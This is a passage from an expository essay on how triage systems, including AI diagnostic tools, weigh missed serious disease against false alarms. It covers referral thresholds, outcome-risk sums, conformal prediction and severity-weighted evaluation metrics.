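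A threshold of 3% implies that missing a cancer is 97/3, or about 32, times as bad as an unnecessary urgent referral. At 5% the ratio was 19 to 1. NICE describes weighing the financial costs and clinical harms of wider referral, but it did not calculate the threshold from measured costs and harms. In a later reply to consultation comments, it calls the approach pragmatic and based on consensus. The 32 to 1 ratio therefore follows from the committee's judgement and is not independent evidence of how bad a missed cancer is.

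The exceptions mostly fit the formula. NICE set no threshold for tests that family doctors can order themselves, such as chest X-rays, which burden patients much less than a specialist referral. It also made recommendations for children at risks below 3%, where a missed cancer could take many more years of life. A single threshold for adults is harder to defend, because some cancers are much more treatable than others. Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* argues that the panel gave no convincing reason for relying on simple combinations of symptoms instead of a more sophisticated assessment of each patient's risk.

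*The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effect of a lower threshold by searching the records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 or over for signs of 11 common cancers. The table counts investigations, not people, because one person can qualify for investigation for more than one cancer.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Urgent investigations per 100,000 people aged 40 or over |
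|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 to 1 | 5,682 |
| 2% | 49 to 1 | 6,156 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 12,932 |

Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would increase the total by only 8%, but lowering it to 1% would more than double the total, because many common symptoms carry a cancer risk between 1% and 2%. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the number would rise about 24-fold, from 140 to 3,342 per 100,000. Moore and colleagues did not estimate how many lives earlier diagnosis would save, so their figures are not enough to judge whether a lower threshold would justify the increase.

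### Accepted miss rates for heart attacks

Emergency physicians have argued more often about an acceptable miss rate than about a referral threshold. In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) accepted a miss rate of 1% to 2% for patients with a suspected heart attack whose heart tracing does not show the most obvious signs. The miss rate is the share who have a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days, meaning death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart.

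Surveys cast doubt on the college's belief that most patients and clinicians would agree with this rate. Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, first asked emergency clinicians what miss rate they would accept. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, repeated the question at a 2018 conference. Of 509 respondents, 47% would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 29% would accept 1% to 2%. Three years after the college's guideline, Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, found almost the same split among 126 respondents. The respondents were volunteers at a medical conference, and the word "missed" may have made some of them think of lawsuits. The answers also don't distinguish between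 types of cardiac event, although in one study that Samuels and colleagues cite, 58% of the events were procedures rather than heart attacks or deaths.

A referral threshold applies to each patient's risk, whereas a miss rate is an average over a group. If a hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 2%, the average risk of those patients would be lower than 2%, perhaps much lower. A hospital that aimed for an average of 2% could reach it while sending home some patients with a risk of 10%.

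The miss rate also depends on which group it is measured in. In the example of 10,000 patients, the system misses 5% of the people with the disease, but only 0.06% of the people it does not flag have the disease. If the system flagged nobody, it would miss every case, but only 1% of the people sent home would have the disease, which would meet a limit of 1% to 2%.

*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 313 Dutch family doctors. About 70% would accept missing acute coronary syndrome in 0.1% to 1.0% of patients without typical symptoms, and three-quarters wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each true case. The paper concludes that clinical judgement alone cannot meet both limits. Keeping misses below 1% would require referring almost everyone, while keeping unnecessary referrals to between 25 and 50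 per case would mean missing 1% to 5%. A better test could narrow that gap in a way that a stricter target cannot.

One argument for the 2% figure does weigh harm against benefit. Harskamp and colleagues cite a proposal by Kline and colleagues to stop testing when the harm from more tests is at least as great as the expected benefit, which they put at a risk of about 2%. As a threshold for individual patients, that implies a missed case is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. *Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings*, a study of a chest-pain score used before patients reach hospital, reports that 4.7% of the patients rated low risk had a major cardiac event. The researchers compare this with the 2% limit still used for emergency departments but say that the limit is not absolute.

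### What false alarms cost

The cost formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but a false alarm does more harm when the service is busy, because it can delay someone with a real emergency. Tomaszewski, in *ACEP Clinical Policy*, reports that emergency departments have lowered their miss rates for heart attacks, but that this has led to more false positives, longer stays and excessive testing. In England, demand for endoscopy of the lower bowel doubled between 2012 and 2017, and Moore and colleagues warn that the extra patients with possible stomach cancer would go to endoscopy services already under strain. A ratio that works for the first hundred referrals may therefore be too high once later referrals fill the service.

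Hospital admission carries its own risks. Samuels and colleagues cite a US report in which 4% of hospital patients got at least one infection there. If a hospital admitted 1,000 people with chest pain, each with a 0.1% risk of a cardiac event, it would expect to detect one event. At the average rate, about 40 would get an infection. The real number would probably be much lower, since these patients are healthier than most and leave sooner, but even a tenth of the average rate would mean four infections for one cardiac event. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable harm contributes to the death of one in 164 hospital patients. That estimate covers hospital patients in general, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous a night of observation is for someone with normal heart tests.

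Follow-up tests can do more harm than the referral itself. Further heart testing leads to more invasive examinations of the coronary arteries and more procedures to open them, with no clear reduction in deaths compared with drug treatment. A prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Vickers and colleagues therefore think a threshold of 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy but might be reasonable for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm has to include the effects of whatever the next doctor is likely to do, which a triage system's developer may not know.

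Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Most tables of errors count it as a success because the patient has the disease. Vickers and colleagues avoid this in their prostate example by counting only high-grade cancers as cases worth finding, because those benefit from early treatment. An evaluation that counted every cancer would give a triage system credit for sending men to have harmless tumours removed.

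There is less evidence on anxiety. Moore and colleagues mention it as a likely drawback of a lower cancer threshold but did not measure it. Many people would accept two weeks of worry in exchange for an early diagnosis, so anxiety alone is a weak reason to raise the threshold for cancer. Anxiety matters more when a system repeatedly sends the same healthy person to hospital.

Frequent false alarms can also make staff less likely to act on true ones. In the example of 10,000 patients, only about one flag in 11 is correct. If nurses ignored one flag in ten at random, they would overlook nine or ten of the 95 patients whom the system had correctly flagged, and the number of missed cases would rise from five to 14 or 15. The size of this effect in practice depends on the staff and the software, but because of it, a lower threshold can sometimes increase the number of misses.

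### Who should set the ratio

Patients have the most at stake, but their answers about acceptable risk depend heavily on what they are asked. In *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* (2019), emergency physician Eric Chin and colleagues asked people how often a doctor could acceptably miss a dangerous disease in a family member. Emergency staff accepted about one miss in 100, other physicians one in 1,000, and patients and their families one in a million. Hospitals could not meet the patients' limit even if they admitted nearly everyone.

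People seem to accept more risk when they know the numbers. NEJM Journal Watch reports on a trial in which clinicians showed patients with low-risk chest pain their own risk over the next 45 days and chose their care with them. Those patients were less likely to be admitted for heart tests than patients who received usual care. Patients' preferences are therefore a reasonable basis for a decision once they have seen the risks on both sides, but a poor one when they are asked only how many misses are acceptable.

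Clinicians understand the risks better, but the law gives them a reason to be too cautious. A patient may sue over a missed heart attack but will rarely sue over an unnecessary night in hospital. In a New York study described in NEJM Journal Watch, researchers questioned physicians who had just decided to admit a patient with suspected acute coronary syndrome. According to Weinstock and colleagues, the physicians would not have admitted 29% of the patients if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been acceptable. *The "NUTS" Statistic* estimates that it takes 4,737 medically unnecessary blood tests for heart damage to avoid one lawsuit. Any false positives from these tests, which protect the doctor, harm the patient.

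Hospitals and insurers, unlike individual doctors, can give too little weight to missed disease. A hospital can see its own queues, which a doctor may underestimate, but it may also want to save money. An insurer pays for false alarms but does not suffer the harm of a missed disease. Humpherys and Jones warn that coverage rules based on a diagnosis code can deny care to high-risk patients. They want insurers to justify their thresholds by the consequences of acting and of not acting.

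NICE offers a workable compromise in which a committee sets a public threshold and doctors may depart from it to suit a patient's needs and preferences. Doctors evidently do depart from it. Moore and colleagues estimated that 5,682 investigations per 100,000 people met the 3% threshold in 2016, while family doctors made about 4,601 urgent referrals for the same cancers. A hospital that buys triage AI could set a threshold for each tier in the same way, with patients on the committee and a regular check on waiting times. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right everywhere, since a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital have good reasons to choose differently.

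Any pattern of referrals implies a ratio, so leaving it unstated is still a choice, and the ratios implied by language models differ widely. When people use a chatbot at home, no hospital committee is involved, so the developer chooses the ratio by default. The developer could at least publish it and let users who live alone or far from a hospital ask for a more cautious one.

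## From a disease's tier to a patient's risk

A tier describes a disease, but a referral threshold applies to one patient's probability of serious disease. The simplest way to connect the two is to look up the tier of the patient's most likely diagnosis. The hypothetical patient with chest discomfort most likely has acid reflux, which would probably be in the low tier, so the patient would go home.

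Humpherys and Jones call this shortcut "hardening", because it treats the model's best guess as an established fact. They measure the damage by calculating the patient's outcome risk, the probability that this patient suffers a stated harm, which in their example is death or cardiac arrest within 30 days.

### Adding up the risk of every possible cause

The calculation combines the tool's probabilities with a table of how dangerous each cause is:

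$$R = \sum_i q_i r_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the tool's probability that the patient has cause $i$, and $r_i$ is the share of patients with that cause who die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Cause | Probability ($q_i$) | 30-day risk with this cause ($r_i$) | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
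| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Total | 100% | | 55.7 |

The patient's outcome risk is 5.57%, more than 50 times the 0.1% risk for reflux alone. A tear in the aorta is the least likely cause, but it accounts for more than a third of the expected deaths and cardiac arrests.

A label gives only the most likely condition, not the probabilities of the others. Suppose a tool is 70% sure that each of two patients has the same mild condition, which carries an outcome risk of 1%. The first patient has a 30% chance of instead having a condition with a 2% risk, so the overall risk is 1.3%. The second has a 30% chance of instead having a condition with a 90% risk, so the overall risk is 27.7%.

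The label also comes with the wrong death rate. Patients whom a tool labels as having reflux can die more often than patients who really have it, because some of the labeled patients have a torn aorta. A hospital could correct this by recording how many patients with the label die and using that rate instead. But the corrected rate would still be the same for everyone with the label, even if their risks were very different.

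Using the tier of the most dangerous disease on the list would not work either. Almost any chest pain could be a heart attack, so nearly every patient with chest pain would be in the high tier, however unlikely a heart attack was.

Smaller gaps can matter too. Radiologists sort breast images into BI-RADS categories. Category 3, "probably benign", means at most about a 2% chance of cancer, and category 4A means a chance between 2% and 10%. In a second hypothetical example, Humpherys and Jones imagine a tool that gives an image a 70% probability of category 3, where 1% of lesions are cancer, and a 30% probability of category 4A, where 6% are. Among 1,000 such images, the 700 in category 3 would include 7 cancers and the 300 in category 4A would include 18. The image's risk is therefore 2.5%, above the limit for category 3, even though that is its most likely category. The risk stays above 2%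 until the probability of category 3 reaches 80%.

Sometimes the label is enough. Humpherys and Jones give a limit on how far the full sum can be from the label's own risk:

$$B = (1-q_c)\,\max_{i \neq c}|r_i - r_c|$$

Here $c$ is the leading diagnosis. If its risk is further than $B$ from the threshold, the label and the full sum lead to the same decision. For the breast image, $B$ is 1.5 percentage points and the label's risk is one point below the ceiling, so the label can't safely replace the full sum. If the tool were 90% sure of category 3, $B$ would be half a point and the label would be safe to use. It is also safe for a patient with a runny nose, as long as every plausible cause is almost harmless.

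A tool that reports only some of its diagnoses can also hide the risk. Humpherys and Jones imagine that the chest-pain patient's doctor asks an insurer to pay for a scan, which the insurer approves if the outcome risk is at least 2%. The insurer's software receives probabilities for only the two harmless causes, which add up to 70%. If it rescales them to 100%, it calculates a risk of 0.1%, and the insurer refuses. If it received and rescaled only the three serious causes, it would calculate about 18%. The solution is to report the missing 30%. If the software is also told that the causes making up this 30% have risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the total risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan.

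### When the sum is wrong

The sum equals the patient's true outcome risk if the tool's probabilities are correct for this patient and if, once the disease is known, the tool's other information about the patient doesn't change the probability of the outcome.

Language models often fail the first condition because they are overconfident. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 915 difficult published cases, each with four possible diagnoses. The model's average stated probability for its chosen diagnosis was 90.8%, but it was right only 82.4% of the time, so it left an average of 9.2% for the other diagnoses when it should have left 17.6%. A risk calculated from these probabilities would tend to give dangerous alternatives about half the weight they should have. On a set of exam questions, the model's answers with a stated probability between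 80% and 90% were right only 41% of the time.

Models can also put substantial probability on clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when they list a plausible one. Several did so in *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text.

Probabilities that are correct in one clinic can be wrong in another. Suppose a developer trains the breast-imaging tool where 90% of the lesions are category 3 and 10% are category 4A, and a diagnostic clinic uses it where the split is 60% to 40%. The standard correction multiplies each probability by the new prevalence divided by the old one:

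$$0.70 \times \frac{0.60}{0.90} \approx 0.47, \qquad 0.30 \times \frac{0.40}{0.10} = 1.20$$

Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 28% for category 3 and 72% for category 4A. The risk of cancer rises from 2.5% to 4.6%, and the most likely category changes to 4A. The same image should therefore lead to different advice in the two clinics. The correction assumes that lesions in a given category look the same and are equally likely to be cancer in both clinics.

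Asthma shows how the second condition can fail. In this invented example, 95% of emergency patients with asthma have a mild problem, such as a lost inhaler, and 0.01% of them die within 30 days. The other 5% have severe attacks, and 2% of them die. The average risk for asthma is then about 0.11%. A tool that is certain of the diagnosis, and right, would give every patient this average, which is 11 times too high for the mild cases and 18 times too low for the severe ones. Using the diagnosis label alone gives the same wrong estimates, so better probabilities for each disease would not help.

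Humpherys and Jones split the error of the label into three parts:

$$\eta - r_c = (R - r_c) + \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,r_i + \sum_i p_i \delta_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the patient's true outcome risk, $p_i$ is the correct probability of disease $i$, and $\delta_i$ is how much that disease's risk for this patient exceeds the risk in the table. The first part is the effect of hardening, the second comes from incorrect probabilities, and the third comes from differences between patients with the same disease. The parts can cancel out. For example, if a patient is much healthier than average, the table's risks are too high, and the label can be closer to $\eta$ than the full sum is.

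A developer could reduce the third part by giving mild and severe asthma separate entries. It could also predict the outcome directly, as the emergency-department models reviewed by Ashour and El-Banna do. Humpherys and Jones recommend comparing the sum with such a model where possible. A direct prediction does not need the table of risks, but it does not identify which disease a doctor should look for.

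The risks in the table also depend on treatment, because they describe patients who receive usual care. If a tool sends home people whom doctors would otherwise have treated, more of them will die than the table predicts.

### What is left for the tiers to do

A tier is a rough version of $r_i$, with three levels instead of a separate number for each disease. What should happen to a patient also depends on how likely each disease is and how badly this patient has it, so it can't be decided from the tier alone. But if every plausible disease is in the low tier and the patient looks well, the tier is probably enough.

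Tiers are more useful for showing where a model's errors do the most harm. In the chest-pain example, moving one percentage point of probability from reflux to muscle pain does not change the outcome risk, but moving it to a torn aorta instead raises the risk from 5.57% to 6.07%. Developers should check the probabilities of high-tier diseases most carefully, even when those diseases are unlikely. They should also make sure the model considers these diseases. If the tool in the example had no entry for a torn aorta, the calculated risk would fall below 4%.

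### Severity in the training of a model

Developers can also build severity into the model. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. A severity-weighted loss multiplies each case's loss by a severity weight, so errors on dangerous cases change the model more.

Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, tried this on ten Arabic language models with 32,000 patients' questions and the answers of health professionals. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each question was non-critical, neutral or critical. The most successful of three versions used this weight:

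$$w = 0.5\,p_{\text{non-critical}} + p_{\text{neutral}} + 1.5\,p_{\text{critical}}$$

The weighted models produced better answers overall than models with ordinary training. AraGPT2-Base, for example, scored 54.0% before training, 59.7% after ordinary training and 66.1% after weighted training.

This is weak evidence that the weights make a model safer. The classifier was right only about 52% of the time, and Alansary and colleagues give no separate results for critical questions. The weights in their printed examples also barely differ. A question about a neck lump that might need surgery gets 1.02, and one about gum trouble from tooth decay gets 0.96. If these examples are typical, severity seems unlikely to explain a gain of more than six points.

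Using large weights in training can backfire. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise diseases on chest X-rays. In one version, they gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class during training. In another, they trained without weights and adjusted the predictions to the same ratio afterwards. The version trained without weights had a weighted loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the other (lower is better), and it did better in all five runs. The advantage was smaller for other diseases. For two of them, an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in the lungs, training without weights made no difference on average to the quality of the final classifications.

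The explanation is that a heavy weight makes the model's predictions too similar. If only two answers are possible, a weight of 99 turns a true probability $p$ into a best prediction of

$$\frac{99p}{99p + (1-p)}$$

An X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia should then get a prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% chance should get 99%. Autor and colleagues argue that the model gains little from learning to tell these X-rays apart. Elkan expected weighting the training data to make little difference, but these results suggest that it can do harm. Unless a developer has tested both approaches, it is probably better to account for severity in the decision than in the training loss.

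### Choosing the next question

Symptom checkers and chatbots also have to choose questions, and developers commonly make them ask the one expected to reduce diagnostic uncertainty the most. For the chest-pain patient, a question that only separated reflux from muscle pain would remove a lot of uncertainty but leave the outcome risk at 5.57%, because the two causes are equally harmless.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, developed a method that chooses questions by how much they should reduce the expected harm from a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis costs between 1 and 3 points, depending on the true disease's severity level in *DDXPlus*, and declining to give a diagnosis costs 0.5. At any point in the conversation, $R(h)$ is the lowest expected cost of stopping, given the answers so far, $h$. The value of a question $q$ is the expected reduction in that cost:

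$$S(q \mid h) = R(h) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[R(h, q, a)\big]$$

The average weights each possible answer $a$ by how likely it is, because the system has to choose the question before it gets the answer. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the question with the highest value. They compared it with a copy trained to pick the question that reduces uncertainty the most.

The test used 1,000 artificial patients from *DDXPlus*, each with one of nine diseases that are easy to confuse. The disease counted as severe in 667 of them. With severity-aware questioning, the system misdiagnosed 4.55% of severe cases (about 30 patients), down from 6.45% (43 patients). Overall accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.2%, and the conversations were only 0.14 questions longer on average.

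Li and colleagues also trained a model with the same method but penalized every wrong diagnosis equally. It missed 6.9% of severe cases, compared with 4.35% for the severity-aware model from the matching run. The improvement therefore seems to come from the severity weights.

The benefit may not carry over to real patients. In one of the three training runs, the reduction in severe misses could have been due to chance. When the models could ask only one question, the severity-aware model missed 38.5% of severe cases, slightly more than the other model's 37.0%. The weighting also uses severity ranks as if they were measured quantities. Two-thirds of the test patients had a severe disease, a far larger share than a family doctor would see.

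### Deciding when to stop asking

A system that stops too early may settle on reflux before it has considered a heart attack. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, built a system called CaRDI that takes this into account. When it stops, it gives a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{leading diagnosis is wrong}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega$$

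Here $\Omega$ is the share of plausible diagnoses in the patient's reference list that CaRDI left out, with severe diseases counting double. CaRDI can therefore do badly even when its top diagnosis is correct.

The system's true loss is unknown during a conversation, so the system estimates it and adds a safety margin. Zhou and colleagues set the margin using 441 other artificial patients. At any fixed point in the conversation, the true loss should be no higher than the estimate plus the margin for at least 90% of patients. CaRDI keeps asking questions if it predicts that further questions will lower this cautious estimate by more than the penalty for asking them, which is 0.02 per question.

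Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on 490 patients from *DDXPlus*, 115 of whom had a severe disease. It got the leading diagnosis wrong for at most 4% of the severe cases, compared with 8.7% for the best other method. It also asked fewer questions than that method, about 3.6 instead of 4. Changing only the planning goal, from reducing uncertainty to reducing clinical loss, lowered the loss by 21.5%.

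Severity itself contributed less than it might seem from these figures. Giving severe omissions double weight, instead of counting all omissions equally, reduced the part of the weighted omissions due to severe diseases by 8.5%, and accuracy was 96.4% either way. Much of CaRDI's advantage in clinical loss came from its long lists. It returned an average of 15.2 of the dataset's 49 diagnoses, while a competing method, ACTMED, returned 3.8. When both could return only three, CaRDI's loss was about 13% lower than ACTMED's. Even with its long lists, CaRDI left out at least one severe alternative for about 30% of patients. A doctor might use a list of 15 diagnoses as a checklist, but someone at home would learn little from it.

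The safety margin worked as intended. With it, the true loss was higher than the system's estimate for 7% of patients, compared with 37% without it.

### Conformal prediction

CaRDI's margin comes from conformal prediction, which can attach guarantees to the output of almost any model. It usually returns a set of diagnoses instead of just one. The developer chooses the coverage, the share of patients whose set should include the correct diagnosis.

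The developer first sets aside some calibration cases, meaning patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not see in training. Each one gets a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $1-\alpha$ is the chosen coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, $k$ is 90. If the 90th score is 0.93, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 7%.

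The guarantee holds even for a poor model, as long as new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. But it holds only on average across patients. With this cut-off, the set for the chest-pain patient would include reflux, muscle pain, acute coronary syndrome and a clot in the lung, but would leave out a torn aorta, which has a probability of only 4%.

A model can reach 90% coverage and still fail most patients with a dangerous disease. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 skin images show harmless moles and 100 show melanoma. If the model's sets include the correct answer for 855 of the moles and 45 of the melanomas, coverage is 90%, but the sets for the other 55 melanomas omit the correct answer.

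Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in real images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above it for ordinary moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. The problem gets worse as a disease gets rarer. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), coverage of a very rare class can fall almost to zero while overall coverage stays on target.

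### What coverage for each disease costs

The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each disease from patients who have that disease, which takes far more data. If a disease has too few calibration cases, no cut-off can guarantee the coverage, so the disease has to go into every patient's set. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) states this rule for checks on face photographs, but it also applies to diseases. For 95% coverage, a disease needs at least 19 calibration cases. At the 0.6% rate of lung cancer in the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, a developer would need about 3,200 chest X-rays to find 19 cases.

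Even then, the cut-off might be unreliable. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a model that classifies images of bowel tissue, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations that used 10 cases, but in none that used 200. The usual guarantee holds on average over many calibrations, but a hospital would probably calibrate once and use the same cut-off for months. At a prevalence of 0.6%, finding 200 cases of lung cancer would take about 33,000 X-rays.

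Requiring good coverage for each disease also makes the prediction sets larger. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes an unavoidable trade-off between small sets and good coverage of every class when some classes are rare.

Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, measured both sides of this trade-off in 3,434 Canadians. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and 171 belonged to a mixed group, most of whom had rarer disorders that resemble Parkinson's. When the model gave a single answer, it was right 89% of the time but correctly classified only 10% of the mixed group. Bi and colleagues then had the model give a set of possible answers, with a target of including the correct one for 95% of the mixed group and 90% of the other groups. The sets included the correct answer for 98% of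 the mixed group, but they contained an average of 1.85 of the three possible answers.

The rise from 10% to 98% overstates the improvement, because a set that always contained all three answers would score 100%. Each calibration also had only about 34 patients from the rare group, so few that the rule puts the cut-off at the highest score among them. This probably explains why coverage was above its target.

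Tiers could help a developer decide where larger sets are worthwhile. The developer might set a target of 99% for high-tier diseases and 80% for low-tier ones, although a 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases for each disease. Pooling all the high-tier diseases would make it easier to find enough cases, but the common diseases would then largely determine the cut-off, and a torn aorta could again be missing from the sets of patients who have one.

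Changes in the population also cause problems. When Mehrtens and colleagues changed the proportion of tissue samples with a tumour, the coverage of a tumour-detection model no longer met the target. The model also failed on images from other clinics until they recalibrated it with 1,000 of those images.

Sets are also less useful when there are only a few possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, and most of the sets then contained both. A doctor can't tell from such a set whether to remove a mole, but might be able to tell from the probabilities behind it, because a 4% chance of melanoma and a 50% chance can produce the same set but fall on opposite sides of a referral threshold.

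## Measuring performance tier by tier

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether careful thresholds or training have protected the patients in most danger. If a hospital tests two triage systems on the same 1,000 patients and each makes 50 errors, both have an accuracy of 95%, even if one makes more of its errors on those patients.

| Risk tier | Patients | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
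| Low | 900 | 30 | 40 |
| Medium | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that low-tier patients need only self-care, medium-tier patients need an appointment and high-tier patients need emergency care. Model A identifies 10 of the 20 high-tier patients, a sensitivity of 50%. Model B identifies 19, a sensitivity of 95%, but makes ten more errors than model A in the low tier, where the usual result is an unnecessary appointment. A real test would need to record tier and urgency separately.

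### How much the weights decide

A severity-weighted error puts this difference into one number. It multiplies the errors in each tier, $e_t$, by a severity weight, $w_t$, and adds them up:

$$E = \sum_t w_t e_t$$

With illustrative weights of 1, 10 and 100, model A scores 30 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,130 and model B scores 40 + 90 + 100 = 230. The next table uses other weights and adds model C, which makes 120 errors in the low tier, nine in the medium tier and none in the high tier.

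| Weights (low, medium, high) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50 | 50 | 129 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 90 | 62 | 138 |
| 1, 8, 24 | 350 | 136 | 192 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 1,130 | 230 | 210 |

Model B beats model A under any weights that rise with the tier, although the size of the gap varies a lot. The choice between B and C depends on the weights. Model C makes one fewer high-tier error than B but 80 more low-tier errors, so it is the better choice only if a high-tier error is more than 80 times as bad as a low-tier one. Test results can't settle that, because it is a judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

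Researchers often defend their weights by showing that other weights give the same ranking. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI advice on cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe errors because the rankings were stable. Stable rankings reassure someone choosing between those models, but they don't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

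Some of these checks also change the weights very little. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test for AI that reviews cancer treatment recommendations, gives its largest weight, 0.30, to approving an unsupported therapy. It moved each weight up or down by only 0.05 and found the same ranking every time. This is little evidence that the ranking would hold if a wrongly approved therapy counted ten times as much.

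Weights can matter even when the ranking of methods hardly changes. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorts questions about medical images into three harm tiers and calculates how much of the workload a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. On one dataset, replacing equal tier weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9 roughly halved that amount for every method. A hospital with a fixed error limit could therefore accept or reject the same system depending on the weights.

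### What each measure hides

The table below applies common measures to models A and B, and to a system that sends everyone to an emergency department. It assumes that when A and B are wrong, they are wrong by only one level, giving low-tier and high-tier patients an appointment and medium-tier patients self-care.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Everyone to emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 2% |
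| High-tier sensitivity | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Under-triage among the 100 medium- and high-tier patients | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Severe under-triage among the 20 high-tier patients | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Severity-weighted error (1, 10, 100) | 1,130 | 230 | 1,700 |
| Average accuracy of the three tiers | 78% | 93% | 33% |
| Accuracy in the worst tier | 50% | 89% | 0% |

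Sending everyone to emergency care gives perfect results for high-tier sensitivity and both kinds of under-triage, because none of these measures counts false alarms. *IyawoBench v2.0* includes a program that always answers "refer now", and it gets 100% on the benchmark's safety measure. The benchmark also calculates an average penalty per patient. In one version, sending an emergency patient home adds 50 points and the penalty for over-triage is small. The program that always refers has the lowest average penalty, 0.70, compared with 0.91 for the best language model. Even a penalty-based score therefore rewards referring everyone unless the penalty for over-triage is large enough.

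*IyawoBench v2.0* ranks a different model first under each of three sets of error penalties. Changing the penalties can easily change the ranking, but the figures for the "balanced" set look wrong. The published error counts and penalties imply an average penalty of 0.70 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.91 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B. The reported averages are 1.91 and 1.86 respectively, which reverses the order of the two models.

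Severe under-triage usually means advice at least two levels less urgent than the patient needs. This measure separates the worst errors from smaller ones, but a delay of one level can also kill. Llama 3.1 8B put 77 of the benchmark's 100 emergency patients in "refer today" instead of "refer now". It sent none of them home, so its safety figure was 100%, but its sensitivity for "refer now" was 23%. *ELICITED* (2026), a test of triage conversations based on health records, found that models ranked differently depending on how many levels off counted as an error. Reports should therefore give the rate for each size of error.

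The under-triage rate also depends on which messages are in the denominator. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested models on 300 patient messages, of which 144 called only for self-care and so could not be under-triaged. One model under-triaged 16 messages. The paper reports this as 5.3% of all messages, but it is 10.3% of the 156 that could have been under-triaged.

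Missing answers can hide more errors. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test on women's health messages, calculates under-triage only from answers its software could read and reports the unreadable ones separately. Readers need both figures. If a model gives no readable answer for 20 of 100 urgent patients and under-triages eight of the other 80, its under-triage rate is 10%, but 28 of the 100 do not get the right advice.

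The average error can also mislead. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's level. Over-triage therefore gives positive values and under-triage gives negative ones, which cancel out when averaged. For example, the average error is zero if one emergency patient is placed two levels too low and two healthy people are placed one level too high. Ignoring the signs avoids this but treats over-triage and under-triage as equally bad.

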